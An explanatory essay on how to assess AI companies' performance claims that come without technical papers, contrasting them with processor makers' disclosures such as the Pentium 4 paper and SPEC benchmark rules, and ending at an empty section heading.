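# Corporate AI announcements without technical papers, and how journalists and encyclopedias should treat their claims

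## Announcements, technical papers and the kinds of claim they make

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) usually present a new product in an announcement, which may be a press release, a blog post or a launch event. Most announcements contain performance figures, such as the percentage of problems the product solves on a test or how many times faster it runs than a rival. Many come without a technical paper. Such a paper, like Intel's 2001 paper on its Pentium 4 processor, explains how a system works and how its makers measured it, in enough detail for specialists to analyse it. Without one, a journalist on deadline or an encyclopedia editor updating an article has only the company's own page as a source for the claim that the product is faster or more capable.

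*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogues 139 releases of AI models by 11 developers in 2025. (A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product.) According to the paper, press releases and company blogs have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the place where developers establish what a model can do. Of the 139 releases, 112 had an announcement that highlighted at least one test result.

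### What a company can publish

An announcement gives a reader less to check than a technical paper does. The company chooses which results to show and often leaves out the test conditions.

A model card, a company document on a model's intended use, test results and known limits, goes somewhat further. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that a card of one or two pages accompany every released model, with results broken down by groups of people where the model affects people. They did not intend the card to explain how a company builds a model. Their template accepts that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and they did not want to force companies to "reveal proprietary training techniques". A system card also covers the product around the model, because risk depends on how data, model and product fit together,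 reasoning that *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) traces to Meta. In practice companies use the two names loosely, and safety testing takes up much of the space in the cards for leading models.

The amount of detail disclosed can change from one version of a product to the next. *AI System Disclosures*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, compares two of Meta's model cards. The card for LLaMA broke down the training data by source, with 67% from one filtered collection of web pages and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. The card for its successor, LLaMA 2, mentioned only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources".

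The law does little to fill this gap. California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report with each new model, which they may include in a model card or system card. The report must give the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a few similar facts. Large developers must also summarize how they assessed catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators were involved. The section does not require companies to disclose the model's design, its training data or the computing power used to develop it, and they may redact trade secrets if they describe and justify the redactions. There is no settled format for such documents either. NIST, the US standards agency, issued a first draft of templates for public AI documentation only in July 2026.

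A technical report is a paper that a company publishes without outside review. Some reports describe a model's design and training at length. Others look like scientific papers but have little of their content. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, for example, gave little more than the model's general type. Only the detailed reports count as technical papers here.

Before a journal or conference accepts a peer-reviewed paper, outside specialists examine the manuscript and can ask for missing details. Baack and colleagues note that at the main AI conferences, five to six months usually pass between the submission deadline and publication. A product is therefore often on sale well before such a paper could appear.

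Finally, a company can release the model itself. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights and run it. Some developers also release the training code and data, which makes the model fully open-source. In the 2025 catalogue, 94 releases were open-weight, 35 closed and 10 fully open-source. Each major variant of a model counts as a separate release, so companies that publish many variants have a large effect on these figures.

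This order, from announcement to weights, is rough and works best for checking performance. Someone who has the weights can test a model extensively and still learn very little about how the company trained it. A frank technical report is more useful for learning about training.

### Benchmark, baseline and test configuration

An invented company, Larch, announces that its coding assistant, Larch 2, solves 79% of the problems on a programming test, compared with 74% for the leading rival.

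The test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks (here 200 programming problems) with a rule for scoring the answers. Some writers call this an evaluation. The baseline is the competing or older system with which the company compares its new one, here the rival that scored 74%. Without a baseline, a reader who sees a score of 10% on an unfamiliar benchmark cannot tell whether it is strong or poor. The test configuration is the exact version of the model and everything else that affects the score, including the wording of the instructions, the tools the model may use, the number of tries and the computing budget.

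Suppose Larch gave its assistant four tries at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any try worked, while the rival's figure comes from a test with a single try. Suppose also that Larch 2 always solves 120 of the 200 problems, always fails 40, and has an even chance on each try at the other 40. With one try, it should solve 120 + 20 = 140 problems, or 70%. With four tries, it misses an uncertain problem only when all four fail, which has a probability of (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. It should then solve 120 + 40 × 15/16 = 157.5 problems, or about 79%. Both numbers in the announcement are accurate, but with one try each, the rival scores higher, 74% to 70%.

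The number of tries is one of many test settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies, asks testers to record how much "reasoning" they let the model do before it answers, whether its safeguards were on, and which provider ran it. The provider matters because the same model can give noticeably different results when different providers run it, for instance if one has compressed the weights to save money.

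### Four kinds of claim

Some sentences in an announcement are too vague to test. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. "Larch 2 changes programming for ever" does not meet that definition, and a writer can leave it out. The remaining claims fall into four kinds, which need different evidence.

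| Kind of claim | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable result | Larch 2 has proved an open mathematical conjecture | The proof, checked by mathematicians or by proof-checking software |
| Performance of an available product | Larch 2, on sale now, solves 79% of a benchmark | Tests by outsiders in a stated configuration |
| Performance of an unavailable product | Larch 3, still inside the company, solves 91% | Tests by outsiders whom the company lets in, or a later release |
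| Claim about development | Larch 2 cost $3 million to train, and found its proof without human help | Company records that an independent person has inspected |

A **checkable result** can be verified independently of the system that produced it. If Larch publishes the proof, a mathematician with enough time and competence can check it without access to Larch 2 or trust in the company. Likewise, running a program that exploits a security flaw shows whether it works. Brundage and colleagues distinguish formal verification, which seeks mathematical certainty under stated assumptions, from a looser kind that shows a claim to be likely or unlikely. Almost all other claims in an AI announcement permit only the looser kind. A correct proof establishes only the theorem. It is not evidence that the machine found the proof unaided, which is a claim about development.

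Outsiders can in principle test the **performance of an available product** themselves, but they often do not know which test to run. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines a collection of about 100,000 published results for the basic settings needed to repeat each one, such as the limit on answer length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 180 pairings of a model with a benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had reported results. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. Part of the gap may come from the collection itself, which draws on public leaderboards and may lack details that a company published elsewhere. Even so, a reader who starts from the public record will seldom find enough to repeat a test exactly.

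Few people try to check reported results. In the same collection, 98.2% of the pairings had results from only one party, though that party was not always the developer. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Such a difference does not show that anyone misreported a result, because two honest testers with different settings will also disagree, and the threshold does not allow for chance. Hosted products are harder to check than downloaded weights, which do not change, because the company can alter a hosted product between the launch and the outsider's test.

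If the outsiders do get 79%, they have confirmed the score, but the announcement may have claimed much more. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, suggests asking what exactly the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. It separates what a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstractions such as intelligence. High accuracy in arithmetic supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but it is poor support for the claim that the model is intelligent. Similarly, 79% on 200 programming problems is decent evidence of how Larch 2 would do on similar problems, but weak evidence that it can do a programmer's job.

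When a claim concerns the **performance of an unavailable product**, outsiders cannot repeat the test. The product may be an internal model, or one that the company offers only to chosen partners or through a waiting list. A technical paper lets specialists examine the test's design and look for an unfair baseline, but they still have to take the figures on trust. A test by named outsiders with access to the system would settle the matter, provided that they state who paid them and on what terms the company let them in. If the company later releases the product, the claim becomes one about an available product, as long as the released version is the one tested, which companies do not always make clear.

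**Claims about development** concern how a company built a system, what it cost, or how much people helped it. Using the product reveals little about these claims. A customer can ask Larch 2 a million questions without learning whether its training cost $3 million or $300 million. The evidence consists of computing logs, invoices, records of staff time and, for a claim that the machine worked alone, the complete record of instructions and failed attempts. One selected transcript is not enough, because it does not show what the staff did before it began. Brundage and colleagues recommended several ways to open such records to scrutiny, including outside audits, logs of the development process and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses.

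*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale of disclosure. They averaged about 41, down from 58 the year before, though many of the questions had changed, so the drop is only a rough guide. Training data and training computation were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, although all three release the weights of their main models for download. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported scores. This weakens their performance claims, because a model trained on the answers can score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure.

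One sentence in an announcement can make several kinds of claim. For example, "Larch 2, trained for $3 million, beats its leading rival and has proved an open conjecture without human help" makes claims about cost, relative performance and a mathematical result. The proof may be sound even if the cost remains unknown.

### Unverified and false

A claim is false if the facts contradict it, and unverified if nobody independent of the company has checked it. Most claims in a new announcement are unverified, and many of them will turn out to be true. Anyone who says or implies that such a claim is false needs evidence, such as a failed attempt to repeat the test in the same configuration or an error in the proof.

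*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) takes a similar approach to benchmarks for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. For five widely used set-ups, it found no usable measurement of whether the scoring captures the intended ability. It advises saying so, rather than assuming that the scoring is valid or making up a number for how far off it is. A company's figures deserve the same treatment. "Larch reports 79%; no outside test has been published" is a complete and accurate statement, and it doesn't imply that the figure is right or wrong.

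How much a reader can infer from a missing paper depends on how often true and false claims come without one. The absence of a paper multiplies the odds that a claim is false by the share of false claims that lack a paper, divided by the share of true claims that lack one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of false claims and 90% of true ones lack a paper. The odds then rise by a factor of only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Companies have reasons to withhold details that are unrelated to whether their figures are right, such as protecting trade secrets. A missing paper is therefore evidence of neither honesty nor deceit, but it leaves readers with only the company's word for the claim.

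The result would be different in an industry where companies usually published papers. If 80% of false claims but only 20% of true ones came without a paper, the lack of a paper would multiply the odds that a claim was false by four.

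## What chip makers published, and what outsiders could do with it

Processor makers, like AI companies, launch their products with press releases and flattering numbers. But for decades many of them have also let their engineers publish papers on the microarchitecture, the internal design by which a processor carries out its instructions. The Alpha 21064 of 1992 and the Pentium 4 of 2000 show what outside specialists could work out from such disclosures and where they still had to guess.

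### Where the papers appeared

The best-known venue for new circuits is the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), held every winter. In 1992 it ran from 19 to 21 February in San Francisco. Anyone who missed it could order the printed papers for $125, according to Case (1992) in *Microprocessors Displace DRAMs at Forefront of ISSCC*, an article in the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report. The papers are still detailed. Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026) write in *ISSCC 2026*, a review for the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, that almost every paper comes with a circuit diagram and clear measurements.

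Hot Chips, a summer conference, deals more with whole processors. Companies preview or explain new products there, and the magazine IEEE Micro later publishes articles based on some of the talks.

Some companies also had their own journals. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then a large American computer maker, published the Digital Technical Journal, and Intel published the Intel Technology Journal. Engineers could explain a design at length there, but the company controlled any checking an article received.

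### The Alpha 21064

DEC presented its first Alpha processor at ISSCC in February 1992 and launched it on 25 February, four days after the conference ended. Bob Supnik, who worked on the Alpha program, recalls in *EV-4 (1992)*, a page on SIMH's computer-history site, that chip designers mobbed DEC's speaker "like a rock star".

The chip at the conference ran at 200 megahertz (MHz), meaning that the clock signal that keeps its circuits in step ticked 200 million times a second. The fastest rival ran at 100 MHz. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) called Alpha the world's fastest microprocessor in its launch press release, *Digital Announces the Alpha Open Computing Architecture* (1992), but the version it offered for sale ran at 150 MHz. Samples cost $3,375 each, and DEC promised larger quantities for July. Even this press release came with a fact sheet on the design, which included the chip's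 transistor count, power consumption and internal memory sizes.

Dobberpuhl, Witek and colleagues (1992) gave a much longer account in *A 200-MHz 64-bit Dual-issue CMOS Microprocessor*, published in the Digital Technical Journal. A processor handles instructions in a pipeline, which works like an assembly line. Each instruction moves forward one stage at each tick of the clock, while others follow behind it. The engineers described the seven stages for integer instructions, which work on whole numbers, and the ten for floating-point instructions, which work on numbers with a fractional part. They also listed which pairs of instructions the chip could and could not start in the same clock cycle.

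They also reported a problem they had designed around. In simulations, some of the circuits that hold a value between clock ticks showed signs of failure when the clock signal took 1.0 nanosecond to rise or fall, so the team required it to change in less than 0.5 nanoseconds. Other chip designers could learn from this detail, which a press release would probably leave out.

The article contains no benchmark scores. Its main performance figure is a peak rate of 400 million instructions per second, which is two instructions per cycle times 200 million cycles per second. Real programs do not sustain that rate because they do not always have two suitable instructions ready.

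Eight days after Alpha's launch, Case and Slater (1992), in *DEC Enters Microprocessor Business with Alpha*, compared its pipeline stage by stage with that of its 100 MHz rival, the R4000. They worked out that Alpha lost one more cycle than the R4000 whenever it mispredicted the next instruction. DEC expected the 200 MHz chip to score over 150 SPECmarks, the unit of an industry benchmark. Case and Slater scaled this down to over 110 for the 150 MHz chip that customers could buy, and noted that DEC had released no specific benchmark data.

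The general press could be careful too. *Alpha*, a Christian Science Monitor article from launch week, reported that Alpha chips would eventually reach 150 SPECmarks but that the first ones would be slower. It also said that Alpha would be the industry's fastest microprocessor if DEC delivered it by July.

Inferences from the design could be wrong. Case noticed that Sun's SuperSPARC could start two integer instructions in the same cycle and Alpha could not. He thought that this and SuperSPARC's larger internal memories might bring it close to Alpha on integer programs, despite running at only 40 MHz. But when DEC published its first official scores in November, even a 150 MHz Alpha was clearly faster than SuperSPARC.

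Another rival, Hewlett-Packard, did catch up with DEC. Gwennap (1992), in *Digital Plans Broad Alpha Processor Family*, reported integer scores of 74.3 for DEC's 150 MHz workstation and 80.0 for Hewlett-Packard's 99 MHz workstation. Dividing each score by the clock speed gives about 0.50 points per megahertz for DEC and 0.81 for Hewlett-Packard. DEC's 200 MHz machine scored 106.5, but it cost over $300,000 and would not ship until early 1993. DEC could not yet make 200 MHz chips in volume, and Gwennap judged that the company had "hyped" the program beyond what it could deliver.

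The 200 MHz chip existed and ran at that speed, but it was unavailable for most of 1992. A paper about a working sample contains no evidence of how many such chips a factory can make.

### The Pentium 4

Intel introduced the Pentium 4 in November 2000 at 1.5 gigahertz (GHz), or 1.5 billion cycles a second. Hinton, Sager and colleagues explained the design a few months later in *The Microarchitecture of the Pentium 4 Processor* (2001), published in the Intel Technology Journal.

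Their central decision was to lengthen the pipeline. Dividing the same work into more stages leaves each stage less to do, so the clock can run faster. The drawback comes at branches, where a program's next step depends on a result the processor has not yet computed. Instead of waiting, the processor predicts the next step and continues. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the work it has done since the branch and starts again from there. The path for recovering from a wrong prediction grew from 10 stages in the Pentium III to 20 in the Pentium 4.

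Hinton and colleagues acknowledged that a 50% faster clock might make a processor only 30% faster overall. They also published a chart comparing a 1.5 GHz Pentium 4 with a 1 GHz Pentium III, which readers could use to work out how far the actual performance gain fell short of the 50% increase in clock speed.

A processor's speed is the work it does per cycle multiplied by its cycles per second. The Pentium 4 ran 1.5 times as many cycles per second as the Pentium III, so dividing its relative speed on each test by 1.5 gives its relative work per cycle.

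| Test | Speed relative to Pentium III | Work per cycle relative to Pentium III |
|---|---|---|
| SPECint2000 (integer programs) | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Winstone 2000 (content-creation software) | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| SPECfp2000 (floating-point programs) | 1.75 | 1.17 |
| Video encoding | 1.47 | 0.98 |
| 3D gaming | 1.43 | 0.95 |
| Video editing | 1.38 | 0.92 |
| MP3 encoding | 1.25 | 0.83 |

The Pentium 4 was faster than its predecessor on every test, but it did a fifth less work per cycle on integer programs and a quarter less on Winstone. It did more work per cycle only on SPECfp2000. A buyer who judged performance by clock speed would have expected a 50% gain, but the gain on Winstone was 13%.

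Outsiders can use the same numbers to make rough speed estimates for chips that Intel left off the chart. If speed is proportional to clock rate, a 1.4 GHz Pentium 4 should run Winstone about 5% faster than the 1 GHz Pentium III (1.4 × 0.75 = 1.05), a difference few people would notice.

These ratios compare whole computers, so they reflect more than the longer pipeline. The Pentium 4 also had a much faster connection to memory and new instructions that added about 5% to its SPECfp2000 result. The chart does not give the memory or compiler in each machine, and Intel chose the tests. In the text, Hinton and colleagues put the gains at 15–20% for integer applications and 30–70% for floating-point and multimedia ones, but the chart includes gains of 13%, 25% and 75%, which fall outside both ranges. Readers could find this small discrepancy only because Intel printed the individual results.

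### A prediction from the pipeline

One analyst expected the drop in work per cycle before Intel released any performance data. Intel described parts of the Pentium 4's design at its developer conference in August 2000. The following week, Glaskowsky (2000) wrote in the Microprocessor Report article *Pentium 4 (Partially) Previewed* that deep pipelines typically complete fewer instructions per cycle, especially in programs with many branches, such as office software. He expected the same of the Pentium 4, but thought it would do well on multimedia, where programs do more calculation between branches and the branches are easier to predict.

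Intel's later figures fit this pattern fairly well. The Pentium 4 did nearly as much work per cycle as the Pentium III in video encoding and clearly less on integer programs. MP3 encoding, at 0.83, fits less well. Glaskowsky had correctly predicted a drop, though not its size, using a pipeline diagram and some general knowledge of processors. He said the effect would vary with the software. He also warned that if application speed did not keep up with clock speed, some people would say Intel had designed the chip "to look better than it is".

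Intel had said that the Pentium 4's arithmetic units ran at twice the speed of the main clock, and many people had speculated about how. After Intel's engineers explained it at ISSCC in 2001, Real World Tech's *Notes from ISSCC 2001* described the method for its readers. The chip splits a 32-bit addition in two, adding the lower 16 bits in the first half of a clock cycle and the upper 16 bits in the next half. A second addition that needs the result of the first can start on the lower bits while the chip is still working on the upper bits of the first.

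This was useful to programmers writing compilers, the software that translates a program into a processor's instructions. Some operations, such as multiplication, happened outside the fast units, and moving numbers in and out took time, so these programmers would want to keep long chains of additions inside. The same writer questioned Intel's claim that 60–70% of instructions could use the fast units. He thought the figure probably applied to programs compiled specifically for the Pentium 4. Encryption programs, which multiply a lot, might benefit less.

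Hinton and colleagues also promised that the new features would deliver "industry-leading performance for the next several years". They expected the Pentium 4's advantage to grow as Intel raised its clock speed. But higher speeds produced more heat, and in 2006 Intel replaced the design with Core, which had a shorter pipeline and did more work per cycle at a lower clock speed. The paper was good evidence of how the Pentium 4 worked, but its forecast was no more reliable than one in a press release, although readers could at least see that it depended on rising clock speeds.

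### Shared tests and their rules

Several of the scores above come from benchmarks run under the rules of the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit body whose members include many computer makers. SPEC supplies a set of real programs as source code. A tester compiles them, runs them on a computer and measures the time. Companies usually test their own machines, so a great deal depends on the rules. (AI hardware has a comparable benchmark in MLPerf.)

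*SPEC CPU2017 Run and Reporting Rules* (SPEC, 2020) sets requirements for compiling and running the benchmark programs and reporting the results. For the newer CPU 2026 suite, SPEC requires anyone who publicly discloses a result to follow the rules or clearly label the figure an estimate. A journalist who sees "estimated" beside a SPEC score therefore knows that the company may not have followed the full procedure. SPEC also has rules for quoting its results, covering such things as data sources, dates and comparisons.

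A published result comes with a long list of settings. For example, one page from March 2023 records the test machine's file system and notes that the testers had set the machine to favour performance over saving power (SPEC, 2023). Such details of the test configuration are often missing for AI models.

Outsiders can also run the tests themselves. Chips and Cheese (2024), a website about processor design, has a press licence for SPEC CPU2017 at no charge and has published its own measurements. The writer describes the site as a spare-time project and thinks larger publications with full-time staff could more easily run many tests and repeat them.

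The rules do not stop companies from tuning their products to the test. The same page from 2023 now carries a notice about Intel's compiler. SPEC ruled that the compiler sped up one of the programs by using "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset", meaning a shortcut that depended on knowing the test in advance and was of little use for other programs. SPEC said it would publish no more results that used the shortcut.

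The press reported the ruling in early 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that the notice appears on more than 2,600 results, mostly for Intel's Sapphire Rapids server processors. "Invalidates" is the journalist's word. SPEC kept the results in its database "for historical reference", with the notice attached.

Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that the shortcut raised the overall integer score by 9%. SPEC calculates this score by multiplying the results of ten programs together and taking the tenth root, so if one program becomes s times as fast and the others stay the same, the score rises by a factor of s^(1/10). If the estimate is right and the shortcut affected only one program, that program ran about 2.4 times (1.09¹⁰) as fast as it otherwise would have.

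SPEC publishes the result for each program as well as the total, so anyone can look for this kind of oddity. *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*, an article on the server-hardware site ServeTheHome, compares a Sapphire Rapids machine with one that has a newer Intel processor and a compiler without the shortcut. The cores in the two processors are almost identical, but the newer ones run at higher clock speeds. The newer machine was faster on nine of the ten programs and noticeably slower on the tenth, the one in SPEC's notice.

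SPEC's correction came late. ServeTheHome points out that Intel had already removed the shortcut from its compiler when the notices appeared, and by then buyers had been able to consult the inflated scores for a year or more. Still, the correction is now attached to each affected result.

### What the papers left out

Like AI companies' announcements, chip companies' technical papers could be promotional. Hinton and colleagues all worked for Intel, and they repeatedly called the Pentium 4's performance "world-class". They claimed the highest SPEC integer score of any processor in the world but did not print the score, and they referred readers to Intel's website for fuller results.

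The paper also appeared too late to help people who bought a Pentium 4 at launch. In August 2000, Glaskowsky did not know the chip's price, and he listed several things Intel had not yet explained, including how the chip predicted branches and when its arithmetic units could complete four operations in one cycle.

Some chip makers disclose much less. Apple, for example, publishes little about the processor cores in its phones and laptops. Outsiders can still learn a good deal through reverse engineering, by running small programs on the chip and timing them.

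The Pentium 4 is a convenient example because Hinton and colleagues published its cache sizes and read times. A tester writes a program that reads repeatedly from a small block of memory, with each read depending on the one before, and then makes the block larger. As long as the block fits in the chip's first cache, an 8-kilobyte store of recently used data, each read takes 2 cycles. Once the block is clearly too big for that cache, most reads go to the second cache and take about 7 cycles. When the block exceeds 256 kilobytes, it no longer fits in the second cache either, and the read time rises again. The tester can work out the sizes of both caches from the block sizes at which the read time jumps.

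A similar test shows how many instructions the chip can work on at once. The tester writes a program with two slow memory reads and puts simple instructions between them. If the chip can hold all the instructions, it starts the second read while still waiting for the first. If there are too many, the second read can't start until the first finishes, and the sequence takes about twice as long. On a Pentium 4, this should happen at around 126 instructions, the limit that Intel gave.

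So outsiders can use these tests to check a company's description of its chip, or to build a description where the company has given none. The tests require a chip, so outsiders can't run them before launch. They also reveal little about why the engineers made their choices. Hinton and colleagues described a design change in the Pentium 4 that timing the finished chip could not have revealed. An early version had two full floating-point units, and they cut the second one down because it took up a lot of space and added little speed.

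### Papers on AI chips

Companies that make AI chips still publish papers of this kind. After the 2024 Hot Chips conference, IEEE Micro published articles on nine chips and designs. These included AMD's AI accelerators (processors specialised for AI calculations), a chip for running AI models from the South Korean company FuriosaAI, and an IBM mainframe processor.

At ISSCC in 2026, AMD's engineers explained how they had doubled the rate at which each computing unit of the MI355X accelerator multiplies matrices, the main calculation in AI models, without enlarging the chip's computing sections. A newer manufacturing process accounted for most of the increase in transistor density. AI programs use several number formats, and the engineers explained that processing them all in the same circuits wastes power, while giving each format its own circuits takes up space, so AMD looked for a compromise.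 Ahmad and colleagues considered this paper much better than AMD's usual conference presentations, which they said mostly repeated earlier announcements.

Rebellions, another South Korean company, gave the first detailed account of its Rebel100 accelerator's design at the same conference. It had already shown the chip running an AI model at Hot Chips in 2025, but one slide named the wrong technology for joining the chip's parts. Ahmad and colleagues established that Rebellions had used Samsung's technology all along. Conference material can contain errors, and specialists who follow a product across presentations are well placed to find them.

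They can also compare companies. Samsung and SK Hynix both presented a new type of memory chip, LPDDR6, and published charts of the speeds their chips reached at different voltages. At 1.025 volts, both chips reached 14.4 gigabits per second. At lower voltages, Samsung's chip reached 12.8 (at 0.97 volts) and SK Hynix's only 10.9 (at 0.95 volts). Ahmad and colleagues inferred that the SK Hynix chip may use more power at lower speeds. This is only suggestive, because the two lower voltages differ slightly, but the chips would have looked identical if the companies had announced only their top speeds.

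Not every paper at the conference is this detailed. Microsoft's 2026 ISSCC paper on its Maia 200 accelerator gave the sizes of the chip's memories and the number of its connections to other chips. But Ahmad and colleagues thought it was closer to a white paper, a company's promotional briefing, than to a research paper, because it had a single image and a table comparing the chip with its predecessor. They called many of Microsoft's claims about the chip "dubious", including the number of calculations it performs per watt.

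## Why AI companies publish less technical detail

OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023 with a 98-page report that left out most of the technical detail. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a Transformer, the general design behind most language models, trained to predict the next piece of text in a document and then adjusted using people's feedback on its answers. The report gives no further details of the architecture (including the model's size), the hardware, the computing power used in training, the data or the training method. OpenAI's stated reasons were "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

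OpenAI also left the amounts of computing power out of its charts. One chart compares GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, with the loss OpenAI had predicted from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The prediction was close. But the horizontal axis sets GPT-4's computing power at 1 and gives every other model's as a fraction of that, so readers can see that the method worked but not how much computing power GPT-4 took.

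The company was far more open about its tests. It listed how many worked examples it gave the model before each benchmark's questions, and it described its checks for contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. When it found that it had accidentally included parts of one benchmark in the training data, it dropped that benchmark from its results. So a company can explain how it tested a model without revealing how it built the model, and most of the reasons for secrecy apply only to the building process.

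Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company kept details of GPT-4 secret mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment" and OpenAI did not want rivals to copy the model quickly (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*). He expected safety to become a more important reason as models became capable of greater harm. Asked how OpenAI had reduced GPT-4's tendency to invent facts, known as hallucination, Sutskever answered, "We just teach it not to hallucinate." Two of his colleagues gave slightly more detail, mentioning a bigger model, more data and about six months of adjustment after the main training.

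### Ease of copying

If a company publishes how it trained its model, a rival may be able to use the method in its next training run, on chips it already owns. Intel faced less of this risk when it published its paper on the Pentium 4, because a rival still needed a factory and several years to make anything similar.

Google researchers published the Transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it (the T stands for "Transformer"). The only thing OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4's architecture was that ituses this design. According to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, a current researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, told the Financial Times that they could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper for general use now.

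By then DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. The Financial Times reported the change in April 2025, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to The Next Web's summary of that report, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, meant to protect the company's lead. Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that researchers needed several approvals to publish and that some papers faced a six-month embargo. These claims come from one newspaper's mostly unnamed sources, and an embargo delays a paper rather than suppressing it, but the account is consistent with what Sutskever said openly about OpenAI.

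According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that the company had also held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, along with work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. This has little to do with preventing copying, since a rival can't build a better model by learning that Google's is weak at something. If companies filter papers about their products this way, a missing paper counts against a claim somewhat more than it would if they were only guarding trade secrets.

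Fear of copying also only partly explains the secrecy. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of chips, so few rivals could use a full description of how to train one. Those few can also learn about a competitor's methods by hiring its staff or studying its product's answers. Secrecy probably delays rivals by some months, which may still be very valuable in this market.

Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) argue in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that companies should publish how much computing power they use to train each model. The companies already have the figure, so they could release it at once. Outsiders rely on estimates, mostly from the research group Epoch AI, and these can be off by a factor of 30 or more. With errors that large, outsiders cannot tell whether a new model used ten times as much computing power as its predecessor or the same amount.

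Ritchie and colleagues want the figure because it would help show how much recent progress came from more computing and how much from better methods. A rival would want it too, to help it decide whether to buy more chips or look for a better method. This makes the competitive case for keeping the figure secret stronger than it looks, although the public also has a strong interest in knowing it.

Disclosing a test configuration seems much less useful to rivals. Knowing that a company allowed four tries at each problem, for example, does not help anyone build a model. AI agents are an exception, because the tools and instructions used in the test may be a valuable part of the product. A company could keep those private and still state the number of tries, the model version and the baseline's settings.

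### What customers ask for

Chip makers had a commercial reason to publish details of their designs. Compiler writers needed those details, and a chip with poor compilers would have run customers' software slowly. An AI company's customers send text to the model and get text back. They need to know the price, the length limits and how to connect their software, but they don't need to know how the model was trained.

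Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclose much more than companies that sell to the public, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of AI companies' disclosures by researchers at Stanford and other universities. On "upstream" topics such as data, computing power and training methods, the four business suppliers scored about five times as many points on average as the other nine companies. Business customers may ask more questions, for instance because their lawyers want to know where the training data came from. If so, the low level of disclosure elsewhere reflects weak demand as much as a need for secrecy.

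The sample includes only four business suppliers, though, so the pattern could have other causes. These suppliers also differ from OpenAI and Google in size and in how advanced their models are. Even customers with no interest in architecture have good reason to care about testing. For example, a hospital that buys software to summarise patients' records needs to know how often the summaries are wrong.

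### Lawsuits over training data

A detailed list of training data could help people who want to sue. Copyright holders have brought many cases against AI companies, and Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one of them, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. With that much money at risk, a company's lawyers are likely to prefer a phrase such as "publicly available data" to a list of sources. Meta's move to roughly that wording between LLaMA and LLaMA 2 fits this explanation.

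The evidence is circumstantial, however. OpenAI did not mention legal risk in the GPT-4 report, and a company that feared lawsuits would have little reason to say so. The threat of copyright claims also doesn't explain why companies withhold a model's size or the number of chips used to train it. Silence is an imperfect defence as well, since a court can order a company to hand over records about its data.

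IBM, by contrast, was the only company in the 2025 Index to describe its training data well enough for outside researchers to reproduce it, and the only one to give outsiders such as auditors access to the data, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Such openness is easier for a company that chose its data with disclosure in mind. A company that has already trained on legally doubtful material takes a risk by disclosing it.

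### Safety

Publishing a method for training a very capable model could help people do harm. This is a reasonable argument for withholding technical details, and it gets stronger as models improve. A compromise is to share the details only with people who can be trusted. OpenAI said in the GPT-4 report that it planned to give further technical details to outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

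AI companies disagree about whether technical detail is too dangerous to publish. Most of the releases in the 2025 catalogue by Baack and colleagues had downloadable weights, and a working model is more useful to someone planning misuse than a paper about one. OpenAI's concern may still be sincere, since the most capable models may warrant more caution.

The argument also cannot justify withholding the results of safety tests, except for details that would help an attacker. Yet companies have sometimes been slow to publish even these results.

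### Late and missing documents

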